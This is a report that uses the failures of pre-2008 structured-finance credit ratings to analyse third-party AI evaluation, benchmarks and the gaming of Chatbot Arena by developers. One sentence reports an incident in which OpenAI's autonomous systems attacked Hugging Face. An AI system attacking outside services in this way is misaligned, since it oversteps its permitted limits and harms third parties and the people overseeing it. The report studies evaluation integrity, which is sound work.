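# What structured-finance rating failures teach about third-party AI evaluation

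## How structured-finance ratings and third-party AI evaluations work

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of these grades. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, these credit rating agencies graded enormous quantities of structured-finance securities, which are bonds that banks create by pooling loans and splitting the income among several classes of investor. By dollar value, most of these bonds got AAA, the top grade. From July 2007 on, the agencies downgraded the bonds by the thousand, and losses on them played a key part in the crisis.

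Third-party AI evaluation is much newer. An organization other than the developer (the company that builds an AI model) tests the model or examines how the developer manages its risks. In both fields, people rely on an outsider's judgment because they cannot easily do the assessment themselves. For example, an investor doesn't have time to read ten thousand mortgage files, and a legislator cannot test a language model.

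### From home loans to a AAA bond

A bank might pool 100 home loans of $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million, and place them in a company that exists only to hold them. The company issues bonds to investors, who receive the homeowners' monthly payments. These bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or RMBS. The bank, known as the arranger, divides the claims into ranked slices, or tranches, so that investors don't all bear an equal share of every loss. Incoming money pays the top tranche first and then each lower tranche in order, an arrangement called a waterfall. Losses reach the bottom tranche first and then move up.

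*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes a typical deal as 80 percent AAA bonds, 15 percent AA and A, 3 percent BBB, and 2 percent at the bottom. For the $10 million pool, that is $8 million, $1.5 million, $300,000 and $200,000. If foreclosure recovers half of each failed loan, every default costs the pool $50,000, ignoring interest.

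| Defaults among the 100 loans | Loss to the pool | Bottom slice ($200,000) | BBB ($300,000) | A and AA ($1.5 million) | AAA ($8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | gone | intact | intact | intact |
| 10 | 5% | gone | gone | intact | intact |
| 40 | 20% | gone | gone | gone | intact |
| 50 | 25% | gone | gone | gone | loses $500,000 |

The AAA holders lose nothing until the forty-first default. No single loan in the pool would get a AAA rating, but four-fifths of the money raised against the pool has one, because $2 million from other investors absorbs losses first. Analysts call this protection the tranche's credit support.

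The BBB tranche is thin. It starts to take losses once the pool has lost 2 percent, and six more defaults wipe it out. Arrangers bought tranches like this one, then pooled and sliced them again to make a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, an address to the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies, Levin (2010) described a CDO that might hold BBB securities from 100 different mortgage pools. With 100 pools like the one above, the CDO would hold $30 million of BBB bonds. The typical CDO in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report was 76 percent AAA, 14 percent A to AA, 6 percent BBB and 4 percent bottom slice. At those proportions, $22.8 million of the $30 million becomes AAA, and the other $7.2 million absorbs losses first.

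If 600 of the 10,000 homeowners default and the defaults are concentrated in 20 pools, with 30 in each, those pools' BBB tranches become worthless and the CDO loses $6 million, but its AAA holders lose nothing. If the same 600 defaults are spread evenly, six to a pool, each BBB tranche loses $100,000 and the CDO loses $10 million, of which its AAA holders bear $2.8 million. With ten defaults in every pool, the whole CDO is worthless, including its AAA tranche, while the AAA holders of the original RMBS still lose nothing. The CDO's AAA tranche was therefore much more fragile than those of the original RMBS, and its safety depended on default correlation, the degree to which borrowers or securities tend to fail at the same time.

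### What the grade claimed and who used it

The scale runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB, then BB, B and CCC, down to D for a debt already in default. (Moody's writes Aaa and Baa where the others write AAA and BBB.) Ratings of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and those below are speculative, or junk. S&P grades by the probability of default, while Moody's grades by expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the average share of the investment that holders would lose in a default. Moody's benchmark for Aaa was an expected loss below 0.0016 percent over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1, the highest of its three Baa grades, the limit was $6,050.

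To rate an RMBS tranche, Moody's analysts estimated how much the pool would lose and how far actual losses might differ from that estimate. They then calculated how much of those losses would exceed the tranche's credit support and compared that amount with the benchmarks. A committee of analysts and managers voted on the result.

Agencies gave the same letters to ordinary company bonds, but there the letters meant something different. *Ratings in structured finance* (2008), from the Committee on the Global Financial System, explains why. A company's rating rests on an analyst's view of whether that firm could survive a downturn. In a large pool of mortgages, the bad luck of individual households averages out, leaving exposure to the economy as a whole, especially house prices. A rating on an RMBS tranche is therefore mostly a judgment about how bad the economy could get. Even before the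 mortgage boom, *The credit rating industry* (1994), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that agencies ranked default risk accurately but that the meaning of a given letter varied over time and between agencies.

Pension funds, insurance companies, municipalities and university endowments used the grades mainly to decide what they could buy. Some pension funds could hold nothing below investment grade. Many of these institutions lacked the staff to analyze every security, and they generally could not get data on individual loans. Investment managers who spoke to the central bankers' study group tended to describe ratings as a starting point for their own work. But they were describing their own practices after the losses had begun, and the group warned that its sample was not representative. The group concluded that investors had depended on ratings too much.

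Firms that did their own analysis could still be affected by the agencies' ratings. According to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, the insurer AIG used internal models to decide how much CDO risk to take on, but its contracts required it to post collateral when the agencies downgraded the securities. Those collateral demands helped lead to the government's rescue of AIG.

### Who paid, and what official recognition meant

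John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a manual he sold to investors. His competitors also sold their ratings to investors for half a century. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging bond issuers for ratings and giving the ratings to the public for free.

Nobody has fully established why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) offers two likely explanations. High-speed photocopiers were spreading, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy the rating manuals instead of buying them. Also, bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to decide which bonds a bank could own, so issuers needed a rating to sell to banks and would presumably pay for one. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) gives the photocopier explanation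 some theoretical support. It models both arrangements and finds that charging investors is efficient only if something stops people from using ratings they have not paid for.

The drawback, obvious from the start, was that an issuer who disliked a grade could take its business to another agency. In 1968 the *New York Times* asked an S&P vice president whether fees from issuers might create a conflict of interest, and he said they would not. For a long time he seemed to be right. White found no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to pressure from an issuer, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness then.

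In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began using credit ratings to measure the riskiness of brokerage firms' bonds when setting how much capital the firms had to hold. To keep firms from seeking out a lenient rating from an obscure agency, it counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. Moody's, S&P and Fitch received that status immediately. Other regulators then adopted the category, which created demand for the recognized agencies' ratings that did not depend on how accurate the ratings were.

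The title was little assurance of the quality of an agency's ratings. The SEC published no formal criteria for granting it. Its main requirement was that the big users of ratings already considered the agency credible, which was hard for a newcomer to achieve. The SEC admitted four more agencies over the next 25 years, but all of them disappeared through mergers, and by the end of 2000 there were again only three.

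### The size of the failure

The three recognized agencies were already in place when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to grow rapidly. Banks and other private issuers sold $126 billion of these securities in 2000 and $1.145 trillion in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). By value, 90 percent of the residential mortgage-backed securities that Moody's rated between 2000 and 2007 received Aaa, its highest rating, as did 84 percent of the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built on such securities.

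The bonds issued in 2006 did especially badly. Moody's eventually downgraded about 80 percent of that year's Aaa RMBS tranches, though only just under 10 percent had missed any principal payment when the commission's staff wrote in 2010. Moody's downgraded more than 90 percent of that year's Aaa CDO tranches, and 80 percent missed principal payments. A bond that missed one dollar counts the same as one that paid nothing, so these figures do not measure how much money investors lost. The much higher share of missed payments among the CDO tranches does fit the arithmetic of the two layers.

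Levin gave a worse figure for the mortgage bonds, saying that 93 percent of the AAA subprime RMBS from 2006 had been downgraded to junk. That figure covers only bonds backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit. It comes from a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations chart that used BlackRock Solutions data as of February 2010.

### Third-party AI evaluation in late 2026

AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent of the AAA scale, and the organizations that do it differ a good deal in what they can see and who pays them.

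The most visible results come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or fixed ways of scoring answers that let anyone compare models, typically on coding or mathematics. Developers quote the scores when they launch a model. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, traces parts of the present evaluation system to this wish to advertise what new models can do. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations leave out how often a model writes insecure software and how much its answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so Syphard has a competing service to sell, but the omissions would matter to anyone choosing a model for real work.

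A developer can also invite outside researchers to examine a model, often before release, to measure what it can do and look for safety gaps the company has missed. METR, one of the best-known groups, has said that it takes no money from the leading developers. But critics object that people move between METR and the companies whose models it assesses. Developers and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former insiders are well suited to the job. METR also investigates incidents. In 2026 it looked into one in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

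That incident encouraged a newer arrangement in which outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work within the developer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) noted in September that key AI companies had committed to opening their operations to outsiders. In November OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would have access to some of its internal models, training processes and employees, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said no standards yet existed for this kind of work.

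Governments also have testing bodies. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Federal testing is voluntary for companies. In August, Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the administration had settled the details of tests for models' hacking abilities but had not said what it would measure or how it would report the results. The framework was still not public the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

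Businesses and public agencies use scores and commissioned tests to choose a model. Developers use outside findings to fix a model or add safeguards, and they cite them publicly as reasons to trust the product. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. That leaves out the government institutes, though they too depend on companies' cooperation, at least in the United States.

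The remaining audience is legislators and the public, to whom a report can matter even when no rule depends on it. After METR published an assessment in November of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, NPR reported new calls for regulation. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries are among the governments seeking mandatory outside audits.

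Three failures in structured-finance ratings may have parallels in third-party AI evaluation. Arrangers knew the agencies' published tests and chose assets and tranche sizes so that a bond would only just pass, a practice called structuring to a rating. Sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The agencies' models also gave wrong estimates of how often losses would occur together.

Each of these failures needed particular conditions, and an AI evaluation may meet only some of them. A developer can exploit a published test only if it can adjust the model to the test without improving what the test is supposed to measure. A fee can bias an evaluator's judgment if the payer can go elsewhere or withhold something else the evaluator needs. Misjudged correlation does harm when people treat several checks as independent even though the checkers are prone to the same mistakes. This report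 therefore compares the conditions one at a time, starting with how arrangers used the published tests.

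## Subprime CDOs built backward from published rating models

The rating agencies published their criteria for rating CDOs and gave away software that applied them: CDO Evaluator at S&P, VECTOR at Fitch and CDOROM at Moody's. An arranger who wanted a AAA grade for most of a CDO could run a list of bonds through one of these programs and see how large a AAA tranche the bonds would support before requesting a rating.

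The agencies regarded openness as a safeguard. In *Testimony of Deven Sharma*, S&P's president said that the agency kept its criteria "open to market comment and scrutiny" and that this made its ratings more consistent and objective. Openness also had a practical purpose, because many CDO managers could keep trading for several years after a deal closed, and a bad trade could weaken the pool. In *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) describe a $300 million deal whose terms required running S&P's monitoring program after sales and purchases to confirm that the portfolio still passed. People outside S&P needed the program to run this check.

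### How the test worked

S&P compared two default rates for each tranche. The scenario default rate was the share of the pool that could default in S&P's test, and the tranche had to withstand those defaults without missing a payment. The break-even default rate was the largest share that could default before the tranche missed a payment. A tranche passed if its break-even rate was at least as high as its scenario rate.

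The agency's software calculated the scenario rate. It gave each asset in the pool a default probability based on its type, rating and maturity, then simulated the pool's defaults many times, using an assumption about default correlation discussed in a later section. In the S&P tables that Benmelech and Dlugosz used, a AAA company bond had a 0.14 percent chance of defaulting within seven years. For a AAA tranche backed by seven-year loans, the scenario rate was therefore the lowest percentage s for which the probability that more than s of the pool would default was no more than 0.14 percent. In the deals they studied, the typical AAA scenario rate was about 41 percent. For BBB, the permitted probability was 4.6 percent and the typical scenario rate was 26 percent.

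The arranger calculated the break-even rate by modeling the pool's payments under conditions the agency specified. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, give an example with four patterns of default timing, four interest-rate paths and four recovery rates, for a total of 64 combinations. The tranche had to survive the worst of them. In June 2006 S&P relaxed this step for AAA tranches by using the fifth percentile of the results instead of the lowest.

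### Working backward from the grade

Suppose an arranger plans a $500 million CDO with a AAA tranche of 78 percent, which leaves 22 percent beneath it to absorb losses. Ignoring interest, if the pool recovers a quarter of every defaulted dollar, the AAA tranche survives until 29.3 percent of the pool has defaulted (22 divided by 0.75). The rating software returns a scenario default rate of 31 percent, so the tranche fails the AAA test.

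The arranger swaps $30 million of the bonds for others that the model treats as less likely to default when the rest do, and the scenario rate falls to 30.5 percent. The arranger then shrinks the AAA tranche to 77 percent, which raises its break-even rate to 30.7 percent. The tranche now passes by 0.2 points.

If the first run had shown a surplus, the arranger would instead have bought weaker bonds or enlarged the AAA tranche. S&P's software made this easy by reporting "excess collateral", the percentage of the assets that the arranger could remove and still have just enough support for the grade. Sizing the tranches precisely saved money. If AAA investors accept 5.5 percent interest and BBB investors want 7.5 percent (also invented figures), moving one percent of the deal, or $5 million, from BBB to AAA saves $100,000 a year.

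Structuring a tranche to a rating is harmless when the test is sound, because even a tranche that only just passes deserves its grade. It causes harm when the model gives two pools the same result although one is riskier, and the riskier one is more profitable. An arranger who looks for the most profitable pool that passes will then choose the riskier one, even if nobody at the bank knows why it pays so well.

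Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of this kind of design in 531 CDOs that S&P rated between 2000 and the third quarter of 2007. These deals were collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), and they held corporate loans, mostly to companies with junk ratings. About 71 percent of the money raised was rated AAA, although the loans' average rating was around B+. Sixty-three percent of the deals used one of just four combinations of grades. In half of the deals, the AAA tranche made up 68 to 75 percent of the total.

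Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that arrangers were using a template that got the highest grades out of S&P's model at the lowest cost. But they offer this as speculation, and they point out that investors may have wanted uniform deals because a familiar structure takes less time to analyze. Their figures on how comfortably the tranches passed also complicate the story:

| Grade | Defaults the tranche had to survive (median) | Defaults it could survive (median) |
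|---|---|---|
| AAA | 40.6% | 48.5% |
| AA | 36.9% | 43.5% |
| A | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| BBB | 26.2% | 28.2% |
| BB | 20.3% | 24.1% |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of tranches, so the gaps are approximate. A typical AAA tranche was about eight points above the minimum, which is a wide margin. The BBB tranches came closest to the minimum. The arrangers of these loan deals clearly had the means to cut every tranche to the minimum, but it seems they often didn't.

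### A riskier pool with the same grade

A simple way to hide risk from a test is to exploit an average. Suppose a rating model uses only the average credit score of the borrowers in a pool. One pool has 100 borrowers who all score 700. Another has 50 borrowers at 620 and 50 at 780, so its average is also 700. If 20 percent of borrowers default at a score of 620, 5 percent at 700 and 1 percent at 780, the expected number of defaults is 5 in the first pool and 10.5 in the second.

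The average understates the risk because default risk rises much faster below 700 than it falls above it. In the $10 million mortgage pool from the previous section, where each default cost $50,000, five defaults would use up the bottom slice and a sixth of the BBB tranche. With 10.5 defaults, the loss would be $525,000, enough to wipe out the whole BBB tranche.

An agency can close this gap by averaging default rates instead of scores, which gives 10.5 percent for the second pool. Moody's and Fitch did roughly that for CDOs by converting each asset's letter grade into a number that reflected its ten-year default probability, then averaging the numbers. Investors' rules could also limit the trick. 58 percent of the CLOs capped assets rated CCC+ or lower, with a median cap of 7.5 percent of the pool. Mixing very good and very bad assets would therefore have helped an arranger only where the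 test, or the investor, relied on an average of scores.

Buying by yield was harder to stop. S&P's model took an asset's default probability from its type, rating and maturity, so it gave two BBB mortgage bonds of the same maturity the same probability. Bond buyers, however, demanded more interest on the one they trusted less.

Suppose three BBB bonds pay 6.5, 7 and 8 percent and have real default probabilities of 3, 5 and 12 percent, but the model assigns 3 percent to each. (These numbers are also invented.) An arranger who fills a $100 million pool with the 8 percent bonds instead of the 6.5 percent bonds gets the same AAA tranche and collects $1.5 million more a year, but expected defaults are four times as high.

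In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) examined which bonds ended up in CDOs. They took 528 CDOs issued from 2005 through 2007 from a list that the investment firm Pershing Square had posted online, and matched their contents to a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities, the broader class that includes RMBS. The bonds in CDOs paid more interest at issue than other bonds. Among bonds with the same initial rating, those in CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as the others. They also cite Cordell and colleagues (2012), who found that yield was the main factor in whether a bond went into a CDO.

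This fits the pattern of buying the highest yield within a grade, but yield cannot be the whole explanation, because bonds in CDOs still did 50 to 100 percent worse than others with similar initial yields and other visible features. Arrangers may have known things about the bonds that the data do not capture. Some may have chosen bonds for clients who wanted them to fail. A synthetic CDO holds contracts that pay out according to how a list of bonds performs, so someone on the other side always profits from defaults. Bonds that appeared in synthetic CDOs did worse than bonds in ordinary ones, and those that appeared in both did worst.

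At least some sellers knew they were working with poor material. In an email that a Senate subcommittee released in 2010, the former head of Goldman Sachs' mortgage department wrote of colleagues who had worked hard to "make some lemonade from some big old lemons". But Cordell and colleagues doubt that most dealers understood the full risk, because the dealers ended up holding the most senior CDO tranches. Two bond insurers, Ambac and MBIA, had insured all the CDOs in the sample, so it may not represent the whole market.

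Arrangers could also exploit the definition of the grade. For a tranche of size M with a random loss L, S&P's default probability is P(L > 0), the chance of any loss, and Moody's expected loss is E[L]/M. A hypothetical $100 million debt has a 97 percent chance of paying in full, a 2 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $50 million. The arranger cuts it into three tranches, and losses reach the bottom one first.

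| | Size | Chance of any loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided debt | $100 million | 3% | 0.70% |
| Top slice | $60 million | 1% | 0.17% |
| Middle slice | $30 million | 1% | 1.00% |
| Bottom slice | $10 million | 3% | 3.00% |

Suppose debt with a 3 percent chance of loss is rated BBB and debt with a 1 percent chance is rated A. Before the debt is divided into slices, all of it is BBB. Afterward, $90 million of it is A and none is below BBB, though the loans are the same. The middle slice has the same rating as the top one, but it loses everything in the bad case, and its expected loss is six times as high.

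If ratings are based on expected loss, this improvement must be offset elsewhere. The total expected loss is $700,000 before and after the cuts, so when the top slice gets safer, the slices beneath it must get worse, and their grades should fall.

Brennan, Hein and Poon (2009) found in *Tranching and Rating* that issuers could profit significantly by splitting a bond into tranches if investors paid the same for a tranche as for a company bond with the same grade. Guo, Kou and colleagues (2024) report in *A Theory of Credit Rating Criteria* that the gains in those calculations were substantial when grades depended on default probability and mostly small when they depended on expected loss. They also proved that, when investors price by grade alone, an issuer's maximum gain from two tranches is the same under either definition if certain conditions hold, but is always larger under default probability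 with three or more tranches.

The gain depends on investors paying for the letter rating and ignoring how it is defined. It also cannot explain much of the collapse, because Moody's used expected loss throughout and still downgraded most of its Aaa CDO tranches from 2006.

### Ratings above what the model allowed

Griffin and Tang found that one agency often departed from its published test, so the arranger was not the only one making adjustments.

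"Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big rating agencies, which it does not name. For each deal, it compares the share that the agency's main model would allow at AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. On average, the model allowed 63.4 percent and the agency gave 75.5 percent. The agency rated a larger share AAA than its model allowed in 84 percent of the deals.

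The agency's additions were largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6 percent AAA and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, the agency added essentially nothing. This helps explain why AAA tranches were so similar in size even though the pools beneath them differed a lot.

Agencies had always said that a rating was more than a model's output. A committee could also consider whether a CDO had an experienced manager, an insurer behind its senior tranches or a backup source of cash. Griffin and Tang found that such factors explained almost none of the variation in these additions. They also looked at downgrades up to July 2009 and found that deals with larger additions did worse, even compared with deals of the same type and year. Those deals should have held up better if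 analysts had been giving credit for real strengths that the model missed. The model's raw output would have been a better guide than the ratings investors received. Griffin and Tang's published 2012 version reports the same pattern.

The agency did not keep to its published default standards either. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA CDO ratings used the default probability that its published table gave for AA. From that month, new deals mostly followed the table, while older deals kept the looser standard. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The discrepancy added about 2.7 points of AAA per deal. When they regraded the AAA tranches using a simple simulation, the published standard and no additions, the average rating was BBB.

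Federal examiners had already found departures from the models. In 2008 the SEC published the findings of a ten-month staff examination of S&P, Moody's and Fitch. CFO magazine reported that about 50 people reviewed more than 100,000 pages of records and over two million emails and instant messages. None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures specifically for rating RMBS and CDOs. The SEC's chairman said the agencies sometimes deviated from their models and did not always disclose when or why. One analyst had complained that her firm's model missed half the risk in a deal, and said the firm would rate a deal even if cows had put it together. But the SEC announced no enforcement action, and S&P's president later told Congress that the examiners had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers.

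A second comparison helps separate judgment from honest disagreement about method. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions of an agency's ratings team with those of its surveillance team, which monitored deals after they closed and had different financial incentives. The ratings team's assumptions were more favorable, and the deals that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in the pools between the two assessments did not explain the difference. Under the surveillance team's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's key test.

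Comparing types of CDO suggests that discretionary additions were not the main cause of the disaster. The additions were smallest, at 8.1 points, for CDOs made of asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage bonds, yet the agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of those CDOs' AAA tranches by July 2009. CLOs got additions twice as large, at 16 points, but only 30 percent of their AAA tranches had been downgraded, though Moody's was still reviewing that market. Discretion made some deals worse than others of the same kind, but it can't explain why mortgage CDOs did so much worse than CLOs. The model's inputs for mortgage bonds are a more likely cause. Griffin and Tang took those inputs as given, and they say their method cannot show whether the model itself allowed too much AAA.

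The gap may also not all have been discretion. Griffin and Tang treat the model's scenario rate as the share of a deal that cannot be AAA. If the agency's rate counted defaults, as S&P's did, that is too strict, because a pool recovers part of what defaults. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's deals, a scenario rate of 41 percent would leave only 59 percent for AAA if defaulted loans were worthless, but the median AAA tranche was 73 percent of the deal, and AAA tranches typically passed the payment test with room to spare.

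Griffin and Tang checked whether payment modeling explained the additions. Among the 408 deals with break-even rates, those with more room in the payment test had received smaller additions, the opposite of what they expected. But a larger AAA tranche itself reduces that room, so the check is inconclusive. The link with later downgrades is harder to dismiss. The extra AAA came from outside the main model, whether through analysts' judgment or generous recovery assumptions, and the deals that got more of it did worse.

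### What secrecy would have cost

Publishing the models made the arranger's search easy and spread errors. When many banks built deals with the same program, one mistaken input for BBB mortgage bonds affected all those deals, and the banks had a reason to buy more of the bonds whose risk the program understated. But publication did not create the mistaken input or cause an agency to depart from what it had published by applying its AA standard to AAA tranches.

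*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, blames the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and a shortage of resources. Commercial pressure could also influence the written criteria. In an August 2004 email that the subcommittee released, S&P staff planned to discuss adjusting the criteria for real estate CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

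Keeping the rating models secret would have slowed arrangers down, but probably not for long. They already discussed a deal's assumptions repeatedly with analysts before it closed, and an arranger who disliked the answer could pay a small fee and try another agency. A bank that brought dozens of deals a year would have learned from the analysts' replies which bonds an agency favored, while a small bank would have learned much less and an investor who never submitted a deal would have learned nothing.

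Investors would also have lost their means of checking the agencies. Griffin and Tang could approximate the agency's model with an ordinary simulation (the results had a correlation of 0.82), and they could show that the agency broke its AAA standard only because it had published one. They argued for more disclosure of inputs and outputs, at a time when S&P was proposing to put more weight on qualitative judgment. Before the crisis, however, investors did little such checking. The yields at which CDOs sold did not reflect the gap between the ratings team's assumptions and the surveillance team's.

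In the records Griffin and Tang studied, the rating agency mostly used its discretion to grant more AAA than its model allowed. Rating committees could also have used that discretion to refuse deals that met the formal criteria but looked wrong. The best argument for keeping part of a test private is that a reviewer with discretion can refuse such deals. People who run public AI benchmarks weigh a similar argument when deciding whether to publish their questions.

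Agencies could have fixed some of the weaknesses while keeping their models public. They could have averaged default rates instead of scores, graded by expected loss, and treated an unusually high yield as a warning about a bond. But arrangers would then have started looking for whatever the new models left out.

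## Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and other public AI benchmarks

Arrangers could run a rating program themselves and adjust a deal until it passed. AI developers can do something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and is now called Arena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

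### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading scale.

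A simple count of wins would punish a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. Each model gets a score, and the gap between two scores determines the odds:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

With a 20-point lead over model B, model A should win 53 percent of the votes between them, and with a 100-point lead, 64 percent. Software finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. The scores also allow comparisons between models that were never paired. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C at 4 to 1, or in 80 percent of votes.

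Each score has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues describe a ranking in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole score range lies above its own. If only two models were ranked, with scores of 1,200 and 1,215, each give or take 10 points, they would share first place.

A single score per model doesn't fully predict how people vote between two models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters mostly to someone deciding whether to replace an old version of a model with a new one.

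### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", went straight to second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that many people assumed the two versions were the same until they noticed that the download lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

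LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version, which ranked below several older models.

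heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically forbade customized models and that Meta had correctly labeled its customized Llama 4 model experimental, though without saying that the result did not apply to the free download. Meta explained that it experiments with many versions.

Arena has since closed this gap. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

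### The best of 27

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tried many more versions than the one people were arguing about. The paper used records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. By collecting a sample of live battles, the researchers identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Developers learned all their models' scores privately, but the public saw scores only for the models they released.

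Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private models, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained. The paper's argument is statistical. If a developer tests two copies of a model with a true score of 1,200, and luck independently moves each measured score up or down by 10 points with equal probability, at least one copy will score 1,210 in three cases out of four. A developer who publishes only the higher score will report 1,205 on average, 5 points above the true score.

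The expected gain from luck grows with the number of copies. The typical random error in a score (its standard error) is about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 after 3,000. For N copies, the expected gain is that error multiplied by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

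| Identical entries, best one reported | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

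LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. The gap was noise, but a developer with 27 entries can benefit from noise by choosing the entry that happens to score highest.

LMArena had a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argued that the size of the gain depended entirely on the spread the researchers had assumed in the variants' scores. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical entries and got a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which ties between models would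 lower somewhat. LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone.

Real variants are not identical, however. Suppose a developer's 27 versions have true scores that typically differ from their average by 15 points (an invented figure), and each gets 1,000 votes. The version with the highest measured score will appear on the leaderboard about 37 points above that average. About 13 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in. The other 24 will remain because that version does win more votes.

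In its note, the operator sees no problem with those 24 points, because helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job". That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, but Llama 4 suggests that it isn't always. Much of what distinguished the experimental version was its style, and a developer choosing among 27 versions by votes alone would tend to pick the one voters found most charming. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, just as an arranger could buy the highest-yielding BBB bonds without knowing why their yields were so high.

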